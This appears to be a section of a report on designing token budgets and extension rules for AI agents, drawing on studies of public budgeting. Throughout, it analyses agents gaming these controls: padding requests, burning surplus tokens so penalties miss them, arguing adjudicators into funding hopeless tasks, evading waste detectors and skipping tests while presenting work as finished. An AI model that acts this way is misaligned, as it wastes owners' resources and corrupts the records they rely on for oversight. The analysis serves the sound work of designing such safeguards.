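A fixed escalation schedule cuts off the rare task that needs slightly more than the maximum budget, and it spends that entire budget on tasks that will never succeed.

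In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a large model's abilities into something cheaper to run. Of 60 runs, 21 hit a limit of 5 million tokens. When the researchers repeated those runs without enforcing the limit, some improved substantially, but the results generally still fell short of the large model's performance. In the other 39 runs, the agents stopped voluntarily. One agent submitted only part of the work with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so raising the limit would not have helped it.

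Suppose an owner has 1,000 tasks, of which 920 are standard, 30 need 600,000 tokens each and 50 are hopeless. Under a doubling schedule that releases more tokens as earlier ones are used up, all 80 unusual tasks reach the final stop at 400,000 tokens without finishing. Together they use 32 million tokens, about 18% of the total.

A compromise is to allow one exception of 200,000 tokens beyond the stop. An adjudicator with a separate budget uses 10,000 tokens to review each request. Suppose the adjudicator approves 70% of the tasks that would finish and 30% of the hopeless ones. If agents learn to argue for hopeless tasks, the approval rate for those might rise to 60%.

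| Rule beyond 400,000 tokens | Extra tokens used | Extra tasks finished | Extra tokens per extra task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more tokens | 0 | 0 | – |
| 200,000 more for every task | 16.0 million | 30 | 533,000 |
| Exception, before agents learn to argue | 8.0 million | 21 | 381,000 |
| Exception, after agents learn to argue | 11.0 million | 21 | 524,000 |
| The same, with a charge that deters 10 hopeless requests | 9.7 million | 21 | 462,000 |

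Before agents learn to argue, the exception is the best rule if a finished task is worth between 381,000 and about 889,000 tokens. Below that range the owner should keep the stop without exceptions, and above it raise the stop to 600,000 tokens for every task. Once agents argue well, the exception uses almost as many tokens per extra finished task as raising the stop for every task.

The charge discourages requests for tasks that the requester knows are hopeless. The owner could, for example, take 50,000 tokens from the requesting team's next budget. This works only if whoever decides whether to ask cares about that budget and can recognise a hopeless task. Models are slow to predict their own failures, so the table is based on the charge deterring only ten of the 50 hopeless requests. The charge may also stop a team with a small budget from making a justified request.

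The owner can check whether the adjudicator's judgement is still useful by recording each exception and its result. In this example, 58% of approved exceptions finish at first. After agents learn to argue, this falls to 41%, close to the 37.5% the owner would get by approving every request. With only a few dozen exceptions, the owner would need several batches to distinguish such a fall from chance.

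The record can also show that the schedule is wrong. If one type of task regularly needs 600,000 tokens, the owner should raise the final stop for future tasks of that type. Raising it during a run would teach agents and users to expect extensions.

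## Penalties for unused resources

Even a well-designed schedule can grant almost twice what a task needs, and an adjudicator who believes a padded request can grant far more. An owner who can't prevent this slack can try to discourage it by deducting points for tokens the agent leaves unused. Padding a request then lowers the agent's expected score, which gives it a reason to ask for less.

The penalty is flawed because the agent can get rid of a surplus without returning it. Suppose the owner charges 0.5 points per unused token and the agent finishes with 100,000 left. It can return them and lose 50,000 points, or it can reread the project's files until the tokens are gone and lose nothing. Using up granted resources on work of no value so that they do not show as unused is called burning. It takes very little effort. In the long-document run described earlier, each model call used about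 130,000 tokens, so one needless call would have used up the surplus in this example.

If a penalty for unused tokens leads agents to burn them, the owner is worse off than with no penalty. Agents that request 400,000 tokens for every standard task and return what they don't need use 160,000 on average. If they burn the rest instead, they use all 400,000.

### Three rules for the same surplus

The owner could instead reward the agent for returning tokens, or charge it for the whole grant and partly refund the tokens it returns. Suppose an agent knows its task needs 100,000 tokens. It can request that amount, or request 200,000 and then return or waste the surplus. The table shows the points the agent gains or loses in each case, excluding the value of the finished task.

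| Rule | Requests 100,000 | Requests 200,000 and returns the surplus | Requests 200,000 and burns the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 per unused token | 0 | −50,000 | 0 |
| Reward of 0.5 per returned token | 0 | +50,000 | 0 |
| Charge of 1 per granted token, refund of 0.5 per returned token | −100,000 | −150,000 | −200,000 |

Under the flat penalty, an agent can pad its request without losing points if it burns the surplus. The reward for returning tokens removes the reason to burn them but encourages padding, since the agent could request 1.1 million tokens, return a million and earn 500,000 points. Only the charge with a partial refund makes the honest request the best one, because the agent loses 50,000 points by padding and another 50,000 if it burns the surplus. This scheme is the part of Weitzman's charge that applies when a factory meets its target.

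One formula covers all three rules. Let *b* be the charge for each granted token, *a* what the agent receives for returning one, and *w* what burning one is worth to it. Each surplus token then costs the agent

*b* − max(*a*, *w*).

The flat penalty sets the charge *b* at 0 and the refund *a* at −0.5. If burning a token is worth nothing to the agent (*w* = 0), the agent loses nothing by requesting a surplus token. To prevent burning, the owner must set *a* above *w*. To prevent padding, the owner must set *b* above both *a* and *w*.

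Burning can also leave the agent worse off, for instance because it takes time, and then *w* is negative. A flat penalty then deters some padding, but the deterrent is never larger than the loss from burning. If the agent loses 0.1 points per token burned, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 adds no deterrence and gives the agent a reason to start burning.

### Saving tokens by doing less

A refund also rewards an agent for leaving out useful work. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and has 40,000 tokens left, enough for a last round of tests. With a refund of 0.5, skipping the tests earns it 20,000 points. If the tests would catch a fault one time in 20, and a faulty fix loses the agent 300,000 points, skipping them loses it only 15,000 points on average, so the agent skips them.

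With a refund below 0.375, the agent would run them. But a lower refund also does less to discourage the agent from burning tokens, so the refund has to be worth more to the agent than a wasted token and less than a useful one. The range between those limits depends on how well the owner checks the work. If the owner notices only half of all faults, the upper limit in this example falls from 0.375 to about 0.19.

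As calculated earlier, the charge can also lead an agent to request too little if a hard limit applies and the agent would lose fewer than about 233,000 points by failing.

Some pressure can be harmless or even useful. Callahan, Waymire and West (2011), in *Budget ratcheting and performance*, compared clinical departments in US Army hospitals. Within a certain range, performance generally improved as resources tightened. Outside that range, performance suffered, and a department twice as far outside lost about four times as much. An owner could look for a similar range for an agent by testing several grant sizes on tasks with known answers.

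### What officials do when budgets expire

Many public bodies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year. The official in charge therefore gains nothing from an unspent dollar, but gains a little from a dollar spent on something of little use. In the formula above, *a* is 0 and *w* is slightly above 0, so burning is worthwhile.

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) examines this question in US federal procurement. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average earlier week, so that week accounted for nearly 9% of the year's spending. Year-end information technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings.

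*Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) describes a 2005 audit of the US Defense Department that found similar problems. The auditors examined 75 purchases scheduled for the end of the 2004 fiscal year and found that 74 "were either hastily planned or improperly funded". They had selected these purchases, so the proportion does not describe all late spending, and an improperly funded purchase may still be useful. The department had also "parked" $2 billion of unspent money in an account meant for information technology, apparently to hide it from Congress and spend it later.

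Rushed spending can do harm as well as waste money. *Use It or Lose It*, a study of US Army reconstruction spending during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, links inefficiencies caused by the fiscal year-end to worse security. An agent that uses up its tokens by editing working code could likewise introduce a fault.

But a late surge in spending is not always wasteful. Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West found in *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets* that spending at US Army hospitals fell at the start of each fiscal year by more than it had risen at the end of the previous one. They conclude that cautious managers build a reserve early in the year and spend it as uncertainty about the rest of the year shrinks. According to Newswise's *Study of army hospitals shows increased but not unwise end of year*, monthly spending was $5.6 million in November, then stayed between $6.1 million and $6.9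 million until September, the last month of the fiscal year, when it reached $7.7 million. Balakrishnan told Newswise that managers were moving expenses forward from the next year and "were not burning through money on things like furniture or computers".

Officials don't manage to spend everything, either. The Heritage Foundation's *Changing Current “Use It or Lose It” Policy Would Result in More* cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the Defense Department lost $127.61 billion in cancelled funds between the 2009 and 2019 fiscal years. Some of that money may have gone unspent because the rules made it hard to use, so the figure doesn't measure restraint. But it does show that an expiring budget won't always lead officials to burn as much money as the formula predicts.

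### Carrying a surplus forward

The obvious remedy for expiry is to let people keep what they save. Liebman and Mahoney also analyse the gains from letting agencies roll over unused funds to the next year. The hospital managers did part of this informally by buying next year's supplies early.

Suppose an agent's owner gives it 200,000 tokens for each of three standard tasks and lets it carry leftovers forward. If the first two tasks need only 100,000 each, the third has 400,000 available and is certain to finish. The probability that the first two tasks are both this small is 0.36, so carrying tokens forward raises the third task's chance of finishing from 90% to 93.6%. The agent therefore has no reason to waste tokens that a later task may need.

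Carrying unused tokens forward works here because the owner fixed the grants. If the agent chooses its own grants, the carryover encourages it to request more than it needs, just as any other reward for returning tokens would. An agent that requests 100,000 too many tokens for each of ten small tasks would start the eleventh with a million in reserve. The owner then has to penalize the agent for the size of its grants as well, or subtract the reserve from the next grant.

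Khalil and colleagues describe a related problem in a theoretical model. A legislature that can't observe output gives a bureaucrat a fixed budget, and the bureaucrat values both the output and any unspent money she can hide and use for her own goals. The legislature gives a smaller budget to a bureaucrat who cares more about the hidden money. Stricter accountability can therefore benefit the bureaucrat, because it leads the legislature to give her a larger budget. An owner who can see where an agent's leftover tokens went could likewise justify larger grants.

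### When saving lowers the next grant

The ratchet principle described earlier gives officials a reason to spend wastefully even without a penalty, because they fear that low spending this year will lead to a smaller budget next year. The Heritage Foundation article cites this fear, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University attributes year-end spending surges to it but notes that little empirical research exists on them.

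A common way to set targets creates exactly this effect. According to *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025), Weitzman described it in 1980 as a weighted average of the last target and the last result, plus an independent increment. Without the increment, an owner who set grants this way would use

next grant = *k* × tokens used + (1 − *k*) × last grant.

With *k* at 0.5, an agent that uses 120,000 of a 200,000-token grant gets 160,000 next time. Each token the agent returns lowers its next grant by half a token, the one after by a quarter, and so on, if its later use stays the same. These reductions add up to one token for any *k* between 0 and 1, and *k* affects only how quickly the agent loses that token.

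The combined rule's refund of 0.5 is too small to make up for the later losses if the agent values a later token at 1 point and cares about all its tasks equally. If it gives each task half the weight of the one before, those losses are worth only a third of a point, and the agent does better by returning the token.

Public budgets often respond unevenly to past results. Lee and Plummer (2007), in *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, report evidence of ratcheting in 1,034 Texas school districts, meaning that overspending raises the next budget more than equal underspending lowers it. *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* finds a similar pattern on the revenue side in the 50 largest US cities. Revenue 1% above the forecast raised the next budget by 0.59%, while revenue 1% below the forecast lowered it by only 0.21%. City revenue isn't an unspent grant, so these percentages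 don't carry over to agents.

The direction still matters for an owner who adjusts grants based on past use. Suppose an agent uses 10% more than its grant half the time, through approved extensions, and 10% less the other half. If the adjustments were as uneven as the cities', its grant would at first grow by about 1.9% per task, even with unchanged needs. Small reductions for underspending give the agent less reason to burn unused resources, but combined with generous increases for overspending, they let grants drift upwards.

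### Granting the stated need up to a cap

If a surplus is a burden to the requester, the owner may not need a complicated charge. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a planner who hands out a limited stock of aid or medical supplies to one recipient after another. Only the recipients know their needs, and the planner can't use payments. The model does not involve AI. A recipient that needs *d* and receives *x* gets a benefit of

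min(*x*, *d*) − *α* × max(*x* − *d*, 0).

Each useful unit is worth 1 and each surplus unit costs *α*, for example because the recipient has to store it.

Suppose the planner grants whatever a recipient says it needs, up to a cap. A recipient whose need is below the cap gets the right amount by telling the truth. Asking for more would lower its payoff by *α* for each unused unit, and asking for less would lower it by 1 for each missing unit. A recipient whose need is above the cap gets the cap and can't do better. Telling the truth is therefore optimal for any *α* above zero. If *α* is zero, a recipient loses nothing by overstating its need.

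Salamat and colleagues prove that every truthful rule without randomness works like a menu. The planner offers a set of amounts, and each recipient gets the one it prefers given its true need. Suppose the menu has only 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and *α* is 0.5. For a need *d* between them, the lower amount is worth 100,000 and the higher one is worth

*d* − 0.5 × (200,000 − *d*) = 1.5*d* − 100,000.

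The two are equal when *d* is about 133,000, so an agent with a larger need prefers the higher amount. If the owner gives 200,000 only for stated needs above 150,000, an agent that needs 140,000 would overstate its need. If the threshold is 100,000, an agent that needs 110,000 would understate its need, because it would rather be 10,000 short than have 90,000 too many.

A cap never gives recipients a reason to misreport their needs, but it isn't always the planner's best choice, because the planner must also keep supplies for later recipients. For two recipients, Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is best if *α* is small enough. When larger needs are at least as common as smaller ones, any *α* up to 1 is small enough. In the standard example, small needs are more common, so the guarantee for any *α* up to 1 doesn't apply.

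They also give an example with an *α* of 10, in which the best cap scored about 0.35 on their measure of how fully the planner meets needs. A menu that offered a low range of amounts and one higher amount, with a gap between them, scored 0.37. The gap saves supplies because many recipients with moderate needs settle for the low range to avoid a surplus.

The simulations cover 1,440 combinations of need, supply and surplus cost, each with three recipients. When the planner used a rule designed for honest reports and the recipients reported strategically, the average loss was highest, at 36.4%, when the stock equaled 40% of expected need. The loss was smaller when supplies were very scarce, because the rule gave little to anyone, and when they were plentiful, because everybody got enough. Switching to the best truthful rule recovered only part of the loss. With an *α* of 0.1, the average gain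 was 12.01% when needs varied little and 7.92% when they varied a lot.

Surplus tokens take up no storage space, so the owner has to impose a cost on them. The charge of 1 with a refund of 0.5 does this. If a useful token is worth 2 points to the agent, each useful token leaves it 1 point better off and each surplus token leaves it 0.5 points worse off, which matches an *α* of 0.5. A flat penalty of 0.5 is not equivalent, because the agent can avoid it by using up the surplus, an option the model leaves out.

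The model also assumes that half the supplies meet half the need, but half the tokens for a bug fix may produce nothing. An agent that needs 120,000 tokens and values only finished work would take 200,000 rather than 100,000, as long as finishing mattered more to it than the charge.

### Telling burning from exploration

An owner who suspects an agent of burning resources can look for signs such as repeated reading of the same files. But Bai and colleagues found this pattern in expensive runs by agents that had no reason to burn anything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve burning, and a detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would flag 40 runs with burning and 190 without, so about five in six flagged runs would involve no burning.

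When the agent used the tokens is a better clue to whether they were wasted. If the agreed tests pass at 110,000 tokens and the agent then uses another 90,000 without changing the code, those 90,000 probably had no value. An agent that knows about this check can get around it by wasting the tokens before it makes the tests pass. The owner could also check whether each file the agent read affected a later step. That would count honest dead ends as waste, although developers often find the right explanation by ruling out wrong ones.

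Publishing a list of approved activities won't solve the problem either. *Principal-Agent Problems When Principal Allocates a Budget* (Terai and Glazer, 2015) models agents whose next budget depends on how they spent the last one. These agents may hide their own preferences by spending on whatever they think the funder prefers. In the model, the funder can learn more by keeping its preferences secret. Similarly, an AI agent with surplus tokens might run the test suite ten more times if the owner counts testing as useful work.

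Varying grants at random lets the owner detect waste without judging individual steps. The owner gives some standard tasks 400,000 tokens and others 600,000, and either amount is enough to finish any of them. An agent that stops when it has finished uses 160,000 on average in both groups. An agent that wastes a quarter of its surplus uses 220,000 with the smaller grant and 270,000 with the larger. Fifty runs at each grant size would usually be enough to reveal that difference.

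An agent that uses more tokens when given a larger grant isn't necessarily burning them to avoid a penalty, because it may use them for checks that improve the result. The owner also has to compare the quality of work done with larger and smaller grants, preferably using tests the agent hasn't seen. If use rises and quality doesn't, the extra tokens had little value, even if the agent didn't waste them deliberately. The owner can use this comparison to justify smaller grants in future, but not to decide which runs to penalize.

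### Charging for an honest safety margin

A penalty on unused resources also affects honest agents. At a rate of 0.5 points per unused token, an agent that correctly requests 400,000 tokens for a 95% chance of finishing the standard task loses an average of 120,000 points. With a 90% target, it loses an average of 30,000 points, so following the stricter instruction quadruples the average loss.

Agents with unpredictable work also lose more. The two tasks compared earlier each need 160,000 tokens on average, but the predictable one incurs no penalty, while an honest 90% request for the other incurs an average penalty of 120,000. If agents or their users can choose tasks, the penalty discourages them from choosing uncertain ones.

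A surplus cost also determines the agent's best margin, as the prices in Weitzman's charge do. If the agent in the model by Salamat and colleagues were uncertain about its need, its best request would be the 1/(1 + *α*) quantile of that need, where *α* is the surplus cost. A cost of 0.25 gives the 80% quantile, and a cost of 1 gives the median. For an agent with the standard odds, the best request is 200,000 tokens at any cost between about 0.11 and 0.67. Above that range, the best request is 100,000 tokens, which leaves no margin.

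The owner can avoid penalizing honest margins by deducting points only for unused tokens beyond what an independent estimate predicts. With grants of 200,000 tokens, standard tasks leave an average of 60,000 unused. In 95% of batches of 50 independent tasks, the average will be between about 46,000 and 74,000, so the owner could start deducting points above 74,000. An agent that pads its requests to 400,000 would leave about 240,000 unused and lose points for most of it. It could still avoid the penalty by wasting enough tokens to bring its average below 74,000, although the overrun test might catch it because its tasks would never run out of tokens.

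Current agents usually underestimate their token use, so a penalty for leftovers would push most agents' requests even further below what they need. A penalty also brings little benefit when unused tokens return to a common pool as soon as a task ends. In that case, software can take back the leftovers once the agreed tests pass, without scoring them or using them to set the next grant, so the agent gains nothing by wasting them.

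## Using several safeguards together

Safeguards affect one another, so adding one can make another unnecessary, more useful or harmful. Most of this section is based on theory and arithmetic, not on trials with agents.

### Pairs that help each other

An independent estimate gives an adjudicator the probability of success, which it can't work out for itself. Ramp's controllers were always right when given the true probability, though a real estimate would be less accurate. Because most of them also followed wrong advice, the estimate has to reach the adjudicator through a channel the agent can't write to.

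A schedule that releases some budget increases automatically leaves the adjudicator fewer requests to review. Suppose agents start standard tasks with 100,000 tokens and must ask for each increase, first to 200,000 and then to 400,000. A thousand tasks produce 500 requests on average. If software releases the first increase automatically, only 100 requests remain. If each request and its review use 20,000 tokens, avoiding the other 400 saves 8 million tokens.

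Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show when this combination is the best rule. In their model of people and institutions, an agent knows more than the principal but wants to spend too much, and the principal can't use payments. An audit costs something and always reveals the truth. Auditing every request is never optimal, but if audits are cheap enough, the principal should let the agent choose freely up to a threshold and audit requests above it. Auditing large requests also prevents an agent with a small need from passing as one with a large need.

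When audits cost more, the principal may do better to audit only mid-sized requests and approve the largest without checking. This works only if the largest amount is so excessive that an agent with a moderate need wouldn't want it. An AI agent that loses nothing by having a surplus would request it anyway. For agents that always want more, Halac and Yared find that the threshold with audited exceptions is best at any audit cost.

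Audits also supply outcomes for scoring forecasts. A refused task has no outcome, and according to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), an ordinary proper scoring rule then no longer leads to truthful forecasts. Suppose an adjudicator funds tasks whose stated chance of success is at least 0.5, and the owner gives funded tasks a Brier score (here, one minus the squared error) and refused tasks zero. An agent that believes its chance is 0.3 scores zero if it reports 0.3, because the task is refused. If it reports 0.5, it gets the tokens and scores 0.75 whether or not the task succeeds.

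The owner can correct this by running a random fifth of the refused tasks anyway and multiplying their scores by five. The honest forecast then scores 0.79 on average. But an agent that values being funded at more than 0.05 points would still exaggerate, so the owner must also cancel that value through compensation. Boutilier notes that the forecaster needn't know the decision rule in advance, as long as it can verify the decision afterwards. An owner who uses compensation can therefore keep the cutoff private.

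Funding requests at random wastes some tokens on weak tasks. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that an owner with several competing forecasters can randomise only among options it would accept some chance of taking anyway, and still reward honest forecasts about them.

Running some refused tasks to the end also keeps the independent estimate from being too low. Suppose the owner stops standard tasks at 200,000 tokens and measures token use only from finished runs. The apparent mean falls from 160,000 tokens to about 133,000, and no task seems to need more than the limit. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets token limits for AI agents from past runs and avoids this error by never treating a stopped run as a complete measure of need. Its method gives no estimate if too many past tasks are incomplete. With 99 past tasks and a 90% target, it allows at most nine incomplete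 tasks.

### Pairs that work against each other

A limit on the number of requests conflicts with a penalty for unused tokens. In the earlier bundling example, an agent allowed only one request honestly asks for 300,000 more tokens and usually leaves 200,000 unused. With a penalty of 0.5 points per unused token, it loses 75,000 points on average. If the agent would lose fewer than 300,000 points by failing, it scores higher on average by asking for only 100,000 tokens and failing one time in four.

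A penalty for unused tokens combined with a count of overruns can miss padded requests, because both checks rely on the record of use, which an agent can change by burning tokens. Padding normally leaves a surplus, which the penalty discourages, and makes overruns rare, which the count reveals. Suppose the owner asks for 90% quantiles and the agent requests 400,000 tokens for each of 50 standard tasks. The agent can avoid the penalty by burning the surplus. If it also uses up five grants before finishing and asks for extensions, it produces the five overruns that an honest agent would average. It then passes both checks, while average use rises from 160,000 tokens per task to more than 400,000.

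The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that an agent gains nothing by arguing, but large exceptions can undo this. Suppose persuasive wording raises the approval rate for unjustified requests from 20% to 36%, as in the earlier invented example. The agent then gains an average of 32,000 tokens from that wording if the exception is 200,000 tokens. If the exception is 50,000, it gains only 8,000, which is less than the 10,000 it might use to write the argument. The smaller exception would discourage such requests, but a task that needs another 200,000 tokens couldn't finish.

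### A combined design for the standard example

Consider 1,000 standard tasks mixed with 100 hopeless ones that no number of tokens would finish. The hopeless tasks give the adjudicator something to decide, since every standard task that passes 200,000 tokens will finish at 400,000. The design rests on these assumptions, and the approval rates are invented:

- Software outside the agent enforces every limit, and a paused run keeps its work.
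- Each task starts with 100,000 tokens and automatically gets another 100,000 if it uses them up.
- At 200,000 tokens, every unfinished task produces one request for a fixed exception of 200,000 more.
- An estimator records the task's chance of finishing before anyone reads the request. Using that figure and evidence it has checked, the adjudicator approves 80% of hard tasks and 20% of hopeless ones.
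- The owner runs a random fifth of the refused requests anyway, as an audit.
- Each request and its review use 20,000 tokens from a separate budget.
- Unused tokens return to the pool when the agreed tests pass, without a penalty or any effect on later grants, and agents don't burn tokens.

The agent's own forecast goes into a log but doesn't influence the decision. The design has no size quota, and its single exception has a fixed size, so it doesn't cause bundling.

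| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Tokens granted | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 if approved or audited, otherwise 200,000 |
| Tokens unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic increases | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions by the adjudicator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the owner refuses an honest need | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The easy task finishes within its first grant, and the medium task finishes after one automatic increase. The hard task reaches 200,000 tokens and pauses. There is an 80% chance that the adjudicator approves it, and a further 4% chance that the adjudicator refuses it but the owner runs it as an audit.

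All the tokens are used only because these needs match the steps exactly. If the three tasks needed 70,000, 130,000 and 250,000 tokens and the exception was approved, they would leave 30,000, 70,000 and 150,000 unused, or 250,000 in total. Starting each task with 400,000 would leave 750,000 unused.

The next table compares the whole batch with two simpler rules that need no adjudicator.

| Rule | Requests reviewed | Tokens used, including reviews | Standard tasks finished | Honest needs refused |
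|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 200,000 | 0 | 160 million | 900 | 100 |
| Combined design | 200 | 188 million | 984 | 16 |
| Automatic release up to 400,000 | 0 | 200 million | 1,000 | 0 |

Compared with stopping at 200,000 tokens, the combined design finishes 84 more tasks and uses about 333,000 extra tokens for each. Automatic release finishes the remaining 16 at 750,000 extra tokens each. The combined design is therefore best when a finished task is worth between 333,000 and 750,000 tokens. Stopping at 200,000 is better for less valuable tasks, and releasing the tokens without a review is better for more valuable ones.

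That range depends on how many tasks are hopeless and how well the adjudicator recognises them. With 50 hopeless tasks instead of 100, it narrows to between about 280,000 and 410,000 tokens. If the adjudicator can't tell the two groups apart and approves 70% of each, one of the simpler rules is always better. An owner without a useful independent estimate should therefore choose a final stop without the adjudicator.

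In this batch, the audits use 4 million tokens on 20 refused requests, four of which finish. This suggests that a fifth of refusals were mistaken, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 6% to 44%. The owner would need several batches to judge the adjudicator.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar combination on AI agents handling simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks. Software divided each task into parts and gave each part one grant, based on past runs. A part that ran out could draw on a fixed reserve shared across the whole task. In ordinary conditions, a Qwen model's success rate was 76% with or without these controls, and a DeepSeek model's was 86% with them and 83% without. Token use changed by less than 2%.

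The reserve helped when the researchers fed the Qwen agent oversized tool outputs or false errors that wasted its tokens. Depending on the type of interference, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the full system and 21% to 31% when only the reserve was removed. It used less than 40% of the reserve on average. But in the most severe version of one type of interference, it completed 43% of tasks with the full system and 57% without any of the controls. Chen and colleagues didn't let the agents name an amount or argue for more, so the results support combining estimates with a reserve but aren't evidence about padding.

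### How companies handled requests for more AI budget in 2026

Several companies set similar limits in 2026 for staff who use AI. Because these limits apply to people, they show how managers review requests and what those reviews cost, but not how agents behave.

*Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* (Gurman, Bloomberg, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was planning cuts to as little as $100 for some engineering teams. Employees who need more can ask senior leadership for an exemption. At an assumed $300 an hour, a 20-minute review by an executive costs $100, or half the $200 limit, so an exemption makes more sense for weeks of heavy use than for one difficult afternoon. Some employees said that few people had used the full $300, so the savings are uncertain.

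PMG, a US media agency, limits each employee to spending $50 a day on AI. Digiday's *‘We’re starting to wonder’* reports that PMG chose the figure after a pilot with no limit, and that staff rarely reach it. The pilot showed PMG how much testers used without a cap. According to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, staff who hit the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using different models. Because PMG waits until the second time, it doesn't have to talk to staff about every unusually busy day.

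Brainlabs, another agency, uses soft limits. Employees who use up their allowance show their output to their department head, who moves them to the next tier if the work is good. The department head can judge finished work, whereas a budget adjudicator usually has to judge a task halfway through. However, good work last month is only weak evidence that the next job needs more tokens.

IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* describes how the software company Domino Data Lab gave each employee a token budget and let staff approve their own increases. Self-approval takes no manager's time, and people may restrain themselves because they expect to answer for the spending later. Ramp's coding agent usually approved its own extensions, so self-approval may not work for agents.

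These accounts leave out how many requests managers refused and whether the limits harmed anyone's work. Digiday points out that caps show how much staff used, but not whether it was worth using. Some agencies use an audit log for advertising agents that records each change an agent makes but not its token cost, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*. An owner could use such a log to investigate a decision, but not to check how accurate a token forecast was.

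Safeguards can also cost more than the work they protect. An executive at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that observe other agents, and on storing the resulting data, than on the original application. In the combined design, requests and reviews account for about 2% of the tokens, but that figure excludes building the estimator and updating its records.

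### What a refusal leads to

A refusal can leave a task incomplete, as in Ramp's experiment, where it ended the run. One controller, Claude Opus 4.7, refused an extension for an issue that more tokens would have solved, citing even odds and a colleague's recommendation to refuse. In the combined design, the owner refuses extensions for 16 hard tasks that have already used 3.2 million tokens. Those tokens are wasted unless a later session resumes the work.

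Instead of abandoning a task, an agent may deliver a poorer result, which can be harder for the owner to notice because the work looks finished. The agent should have to list what it left out, and the owner should run the agreed tests whether or not the agent says it has finished. An agent may also try to get around its budget limit.

A refusal sometimes leads people to a better choice. The head of innovation at the marketing agency Roast told Digiday that a limit stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better. An agent could likewise switch to a cheaper model or method if its owner has given it one.

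Granting part of a request can be worse than refusing it, because an agent that asks for 200,000 more tokens for a hard task and gets 100,000 may use them all without finishing. In the system that Chen and colleagues tested, software that can't provide the full grant records a refusal and the reason, and never silently reduces the amount. An owner who wants to offer less can first ask the agent what it could deliver with the smaller grant and check whether that partial result would be useful.
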